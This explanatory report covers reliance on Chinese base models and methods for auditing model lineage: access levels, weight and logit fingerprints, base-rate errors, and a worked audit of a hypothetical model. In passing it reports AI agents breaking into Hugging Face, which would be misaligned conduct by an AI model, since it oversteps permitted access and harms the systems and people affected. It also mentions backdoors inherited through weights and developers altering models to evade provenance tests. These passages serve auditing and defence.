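Naver's choice looks less unusual when compared with those of other Korean developers. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) reports that nearly half of the models South Korean developers released in 2026 used Chinese technology, most of it from Alibaba.

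The pattern extends beyond Korea. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a December 2025 policy brief by Stanford researchers, reported that 63% of the new fine-tuned or derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were derived from Chinese models.

Both figures count models, so they are a poor measure of economic dependence. A student's weekend fine-tune counts as much as a model that runs a bank's customer service. The figures also don't show how many developers could switch if they had to. They do show how far a single problem might spread. If somebody found a serious flaw in a popular Qwen model, a large share of new Korean models might need checking at once, including some whose makers had never dealt with Alibaba directly.

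Singapore's experience suggests that a project can switch suppliers, although switching takes extra work. AI Singapore, a national programme, makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, then in November 2025 released one built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. No single supplier could have ended the project by refusing to publish another model. But each new base model needed another round of training in the region's languages, and the programme still relied on some large company to keep releasing good models for free. If most of those companies stopped, an old copy would become less and less useful.

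### Rules for derivatives of foreign models

A government that wants to restrict foreign models has to decide whether to restrict a company's products or any model built from the company's weights. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in February 2025, takes the first approach. It covers DeepSeek's application and successor applications or services from High-Flyer, the Chinese fund behind DeepSeek. That month the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to remove political censorship. The bill doesn't seem to cover R1 1776, although most of what Perplexity released came from DeepSeek.

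This makes some sense if the worry is about a Chinese company collecting data from officials' phones, because Perplexity's model doesn't need to send anything to DeepSeek. It makes much less sense if the worry is a backdoor in the weights, which an American company could pass on without knowing.

The Korean call judged models by the origin of their weights, at least for models fine-tuned from an overseas original, and the January ruling extended this to components. Such a rule catches renamed copies, but it needs a stated limit on how many generations of derived models it covers. KETI, a South Korean research institute, has published HyperCLOVA X KETI-HAECHI-32B, a multimodal model derived from Naver's 32B Think. Unless KETI replaced the image encoder, its model contains weights that originated at Alibaba and that Naver then trained on Korean images. A strict ancestry rule would then exclude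 the model, even though KETI would be relying on Alibaba only for weights it already has.

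## How much can an auditor conclude about one model?

A government that excludes models by ancestry needs someone to establish each model's ancestry. KETI made this easy by including the name of Naver's model in its own model's name. If a developer doesn't name a parent model, an auditor's conclusions depend on how much of the model the developer lets them examine, which other models they can compare it with, and how likely it was, before any tests, that the model descended from another.

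### Four levels of access

In this table, each level includes the access in the rows above it.

| What the auditor has | What the evidence can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Text replies | The model answers more like a named model than the comparison models do | That somebody copied weights, or that one particular component came from elsewhere |
| Token probabilities | The model depends on a particular training run, if the run's owner supplies the order of its data | Whether the dependence came through copied weights or generated text |
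| Weights | A component shares weights with a published model, or is an exact copy of it | Which teachers or documents shaped the model, or that it has no unpublished parent |
| Weights, training logs and data | The training began from particular weights and used the listed data, as far as the auditor checked | That the records are complete, or that no other model wrote any of the text |

Auditors often call these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they disagree about what "grey-box" means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for access to token probabilities and some of a model's internal numbers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to a deployed system's records, such as logs and system prompts, but not to the model's internals. An audit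 report should therefore list what the auditor saw.

Auditors don't always get the levels of access in order. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data, logs and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because a developer could provide them without the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that investigators often have some materials but not others, such as weights without training data.

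Better access can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 30%. An auditor who sees only text would need about 2,100 samples to estimate this probability with a standard error of one percentage point, but would need only one query if the API returned probabilities.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this kind of trade-off by training small networks to act as auditors. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access when the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Access to the hidden layers was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real response for its response to another input. They didn't test lineage, where the trade-off probably depends on the claim. An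 auditor can use more queries to measure a resemblance more precisely, but not to prove that somebody copied weights.

Outsiders rarely get to choose their level of access to a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that they often have only API access, granted at the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues report that even after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

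### The Cisco and VAIL study

In *Models don't have passports* (August 2026), Chang and colleagues asked whether two kinds of fingerprint agree with documented ancestry. They used NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA says which ones it built on Alibaba's Qwen weights, which on Meta's Llama weights and which on its own.

Cisco's fingerprint combines five measures of a model's weights. VAIL runs fixed text through a model and records the logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates token probabilities. It then uses those logits to build a linear approximation of the model and compares the sizes of its eigenvalues, which describe how strongly the approximation stretches its inputs. The study calls this a behavioural fingerprint, but a customer who receives only text couldn't compute one without the logits.

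For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models, or neighbours, in a catalogue. Cisco took the closest 15 of 184 models, and VAIL took the closest 100 of 1,159. The researchers then calculated enrichment by dividing the Qwen share of the neighbours by the Qwen share of the whole catalogue. For Qwen-based Nemotron models, Cisco's shares were 20.9% and 12.0%, which gives an enrichment of 1.74. VAIL's were 28.1% and 14.9%, which gives 1.89.

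The next table includes the control comparisons, with 95% intervals in brackets. A value of 1 means the second family appeared among the neighbours exactly as often as expected from its share of the catalogue.

| Whose neighbours, and which family among them | Cisco | VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based Nemotron, Qwen | 1.74 (1.46–2.02) | 1.89 (1.53–2.24) |
| All Nemotron, Qwen | 1.27 (0.99–1.56) | 1.46 (1.15–1.76) |
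| Google, Qwen | 0.81 (0.40–1.21) | 1.00 (0.88–1.14) |
| Meta, Qwen | 0.30 (0.00–0.60) | 0.15 (0.06–0.28) |
| Google, Meta | 0.71 (0.10–1.41) | 0.40 (0.21–0.62) |
| Meta, Google | 0.20 (0.00–0.50) | 0.30 (0.21–0.40) |
| Meta, NVIDIA | 0.66 (0.21–1.17) | 0.86 (0.76–0.96) |

None of the controls shows enrichment, so Qwen's popularity alone doesn't explain the Nemotron result. The controls are imperfect, because Chang and colleagues know only that the Google and Meta models have no documented Qwen ancestry. Cisco's intervals are also wide because its catalogue had only 11 models from each company.

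The intervals are probably too narrow because they reflect variation between the models studied, but not the choice of catalogue or the number of neighbours. Several models are also closely related. For example, seven of VAIL's 27 Qwen-based models belong to the OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron series.

The researchers also compared the three groups of Nemotron models. This table gives the average Qwen share of the neighbours, with the range across individual models in brackets.

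| Documented base | Cisco | VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |

Both methods put the groups in the expected order. To test whether this could be luck, the researchers randomly reassigned the shares among the groups 100,000 times. The p-values, 0.00001 for Cisco and 0.00002 for VAIL, mean that none of Cisco's shuffles and one of VAIL's produced an ordering as strong as the real one.

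The methods give different results for NVIDIA's own models, which had a typical number of Qwen neighbours when compared by weights but more than expected when compared by behaviour. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate synthetic training data, so VAIL may be detecting a teacher model's influence that doesn't show up in Cisco's comparison. But the two catalogues contain different models, and the study can't rule that out as the reason.

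Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Cisco sells security products and, in *AI Supply Chain Risk Management*, offers to help customers check model provenance. The podcast Resilient Cyber introduces Manish Shah, who co-wrote the study, as a co-founder and the chief executive of VAIL, whose business is verifying which model a company is running. These interests are a reason to be careful with the study's advice that buyers should use technical checks as well as country labels, but less of a reason to doubt its main result, which agrees with what NVIDIA had already disclosed.

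### From a group to a single model

The enrichment of 1.74 is an average over 22 models. A typical Qwen-based Nemotron model had only about three Qwen models among its 15 closest neighbours, compared with the two or so that the catalogue's composition would predict.

Individual models varied much more than that. In Cisco's catalogue, the Qwen-based models had between one and five Qwen neighbours, and so did the models built on NVIDIA's own weights, so an auditor who found three Qwen neighbours couldn't tell from that count which group a model belonged to. VAIL's results include a Qwen-based model with no Qwen neighbours and an NVIDIA-based one with 38.

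The family labels also group together models that Cisco's own definition treats as unrelated, such as separately trained models of different sizes. A Nemotron model built on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model could therefore have a 32-billion-weight Qwen model as a neighbour, and the study would count that neighbour as Qwen even though the two models share no weights. Other Nemotron models can also be neighbours, which reduces the share that are Qwen. Cisco's catalogue contained about 22 Qwen models and 22 Qwen-based Nemotron models, so if a model's neighbours came at random from those two groups, only about half would be Qwen.

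Cisco treats a model's ancestry as settled only when there is official documentation of the parent and method, verification of the model files, or authoritative outside analysis. Chang and colleagues assigned AceReason-Nemotron-7B to the Qwen group because NVIDIA had documented its parent, not because of its neighbours.

There is some tension in this standard, which accepts a layer-by-layer comparison of two models' files but doesn't accept statistical similarity between weights as sufficient by itself. A cosine similarity of 0.999 across every large matrix is also a statistic, and it would be strange to reject it for that reason. It makes more sense to distinguish a direct match with a named parent from a summary score that places a model near a family of models.

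### How many matches are right?

Even a test designed for individual models can produce mostly wrong matches if true descendants are rare. Backdoor scanners have the same problem. Suppose an auditor runs a test on 1,000 models, and the test finds 85% of true descendants of Heron and wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models. These rates are assumptions, but they are close to those of Stemma, the multiple-choice test.

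| True descendants | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.5 | 9.5 | 82% |
| 5 | 4.25 | 9.95 | 30% |

The test is equally accurate in both rows, but in the second row false matches outnumber the descendants.

With a less sensitive test, a larger share of the matches are false. In the main Stemma experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that four rival tests detected only 7–19% of related pairs at the same 1% false-positive rate. A test that finds 19% of 50 descendants would give about as many false matches as correct ones. Most of the rivals did badly because of the chat templates, and the best reached 81.6% when every model received plain text. The 1% rate is also uncertain, since it corresponds to only about seven of the 672 unrelated pairs in that experiment.

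Published accuracy figures can hide this problem because researchers often test equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that 98.1% of the matches found by Cisco's kit were right, and that it found 94.6% of related pairs. With 55 related pairs and 56 unrelated ones, that works out to three missed pairs and one false match. (Cisco attributes all four errors to drastic changes in a model's structure or vocabulary, which explains a missed relative better than a false match.)

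One false match in 56 pairs is a false-positive rate of about 1.8%. If the same rates applied to 1,000 models with five true descendants, only about 21% of the kit's matches would be correct. With only 56 pairs, however, the actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from under 0.1% to nearly 10%.

Errors also build up when an auditor compares one model with many possible parents. Cisco released the kit with fingerprints of about 150 base models. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of a false match, an unrelated model would match at least one of the 150 about 78% of the time:

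1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* found this effect in practice. With 50 candidates, the representation test REEF correctly reported no match for only about one in ten models that had no parent on the list. (The paper calls this figure recall, but its explanation shows that the errors were false matches.) The paper's own method compares all the candidates together. It removes the closest one if that model is significantly closer than the rest, and repeats this until no candidate stands out. In the paper's tests, the method gave the right set of parents more than 95% of the time. It can still make mistakes when an unrelated model happens to resemble the target, such as one from the same family.

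In a public dispute, nobody knows how many of 1,000 similar models would be descendants. The auditor has to estimate how likely descent is before considering the test result, using separate evidence such as a missing notice or a parent's name in a configuration file. If users first became suspicious because a model answers like Heron, a test that measures how often it answers like Heron partly counts the same observation twice.

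### What a second test adds

At the assumed rates, a descendant is 85 times as likely to match as an unrelated model (0.85/0.01), so a match multiplies the odds of descent by 85. If five of 1,000 models are descendants, a match raises the odds from 5:995 to about 0.43:1, which is the 30% probability in the table.

If a second test had the same rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, a match on it would multiply the odds by 85 again. About 97% of the models that matched on both tests would then be true descendants. However, requiring both matches would miss more descendants than a single test, since only 72% of them would match on both.

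A second test adds much less evidence if it can fail for the same reason as the first. For example, two tests that compare replies might both wrongly indicate descent when models share phrasing learned from the same teacher. If half of the unrelated models that matched on the first test also matched on the second, only about 42% of the double matches would be correct, compared with 30% of matches after one test.

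An auditor should therefore choose tests with different weaknesses. Picking up similar phrasing from the same teacher shouldn't make two models' weights match, so Cisco's and VAIL's methods are fairly complementary. They aren't completely independent, because a model's weights determine its logits. An auditor can check for shared errors by running both tests on pairs of models known to be unrelated and counting how often both report a match for the same pair. Similarly, if a press article and a database both took a model's parent from its model card, they count as one piece of evidence.

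### What "no match" means

If the evidence before a test put the probability of descent at about 50%, a "no match" result would lower it to about 13% at the assumed rates. This assumes that the auditor tested the right parent.

If there is only a 60% chance that the real parent is in the catalogue, the probability falls much less, to about 33%. A catalogue of 150 base models covers many well-known families, but the parent may be a model that its developer never published, such as Heron-Clinic, or one that nobody has added to the catalogue.

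The developer may also have copied only one component. Suppose a company trains a language model with 7 billion weights from scratch and attaches a copied encoder with 0.4 billion. The encoder makes up about 5% of the weights, so a similarity score averaged over the whole file would be close to 0.05, even though the encoder is an exact copy. A developer may also have deliberately changed the model so that a particular test no longer detects its origin.

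*Provable Model Provenance Set* proposes a "non-infringement score", the p-value for the claim that no candidate is unusually close to the target. In its experiments, the score averaged above 0.85 when the list of candidates contained no ancestor of the target and fell almost to zero when it did. But a score of 0.85 isn't an 85% probability of independence, and it applies only to the models on the list.

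A database label of "independent" can also be misleading. Cisco applies it when the evidence is ambiguous, so it may mean only that nobody has established a connection. An auditor should say which models they compared and what the tests could have missed. Evidence of a separate origin has to come from other sources, such as early checkpoints.

### An audit of Vesper

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as checking a stated claim against evidence, within a defined scope and by agreed criteria. Suppose a hospital asks an auditor which published models supplied weights to the model Vesper. The firm behind Vesper provides the model file but no training records. The auditor records the file's hash, so that others can check which version the audit covered, and separates the file into its components.

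The auditor compares the language model with Heron and finds a cosine similarity of 0.998, while the highest score among 20 unrelated models of the same shape is 0.003. Heron's publisher signed and dated its release two years before Vesper appeared, so Heron can't have come from Vesper. An unpublished ancestor of Heron could still be the source of both.

To find out more, the auditor subtracts Heron's weights from Vesper's and from those of Heron-Chat, which is public. The two sets of changes, Δ_V and Δ_C, have a cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with at most 0.10 for other chat models built on Heron. An equal mixture of two unrelated changes of the same size would give this value, since 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. But so would further fine-tuning of Heron-Chat, if it added an unrelated change of that size. The auditor can distinguish the two by calculating how much of Heron-Chat's change is present:

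(Δ_V · Δ_C) / (Δ_C · Δ_C).

Further fine-tuning would leave Heron-Chat's change at about full strength, which is a value of 1. The auditor measures 0.5, which suggests a merge. The auditor can't identify the other parent, Heron-Clinic, because the firm never published it.

Every weight in the encoder matches a published image encoder called Lantern. The projector matches none of the 30 published projectors of the same shape.

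| Component | Wording that the evidence justifies |
|---|---|
| Language model | "The language model inherited weights from Heron, or from an unpublished model closely related to Heron." |
| Later changes to the language model | "The language model probably results from a merge that included Heron-Chat. We did not identify the other source." |
| Image encoder | "The image encoder is an unmodified copy of Lantern. We did not investigate where Lantern came from." |
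| Projector | "We found no match among 30 published projectors. We have not established the projector's origin." |
| Training data and teachers | "Heron-Chat's maker says he trained it on dialogues from a commercial model. We did not verify this, and the firm gave us no training records." |

The hospital shouldn't shorten this to "Vesper is a copy of Heron", which would leave out the encoder and the changes made since Heron. The audit also doesn't show that Vesper is safe, because the auditor compared weights and didn't look for backdoors.

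If the firm had offered only a chat interface, the auditor would have had to save every reply with its date and any version number, in case the firm changed the model. The strongest conclusion the auditor could have justified would have been something like: "On the dates of our tests, Vesper's replies were more similar to Heron's than the replies of 12 comparison models were. Descent from Heron could explain this, but so could shared training data or a shared teacher model. We could not identify the source of the image encoder."
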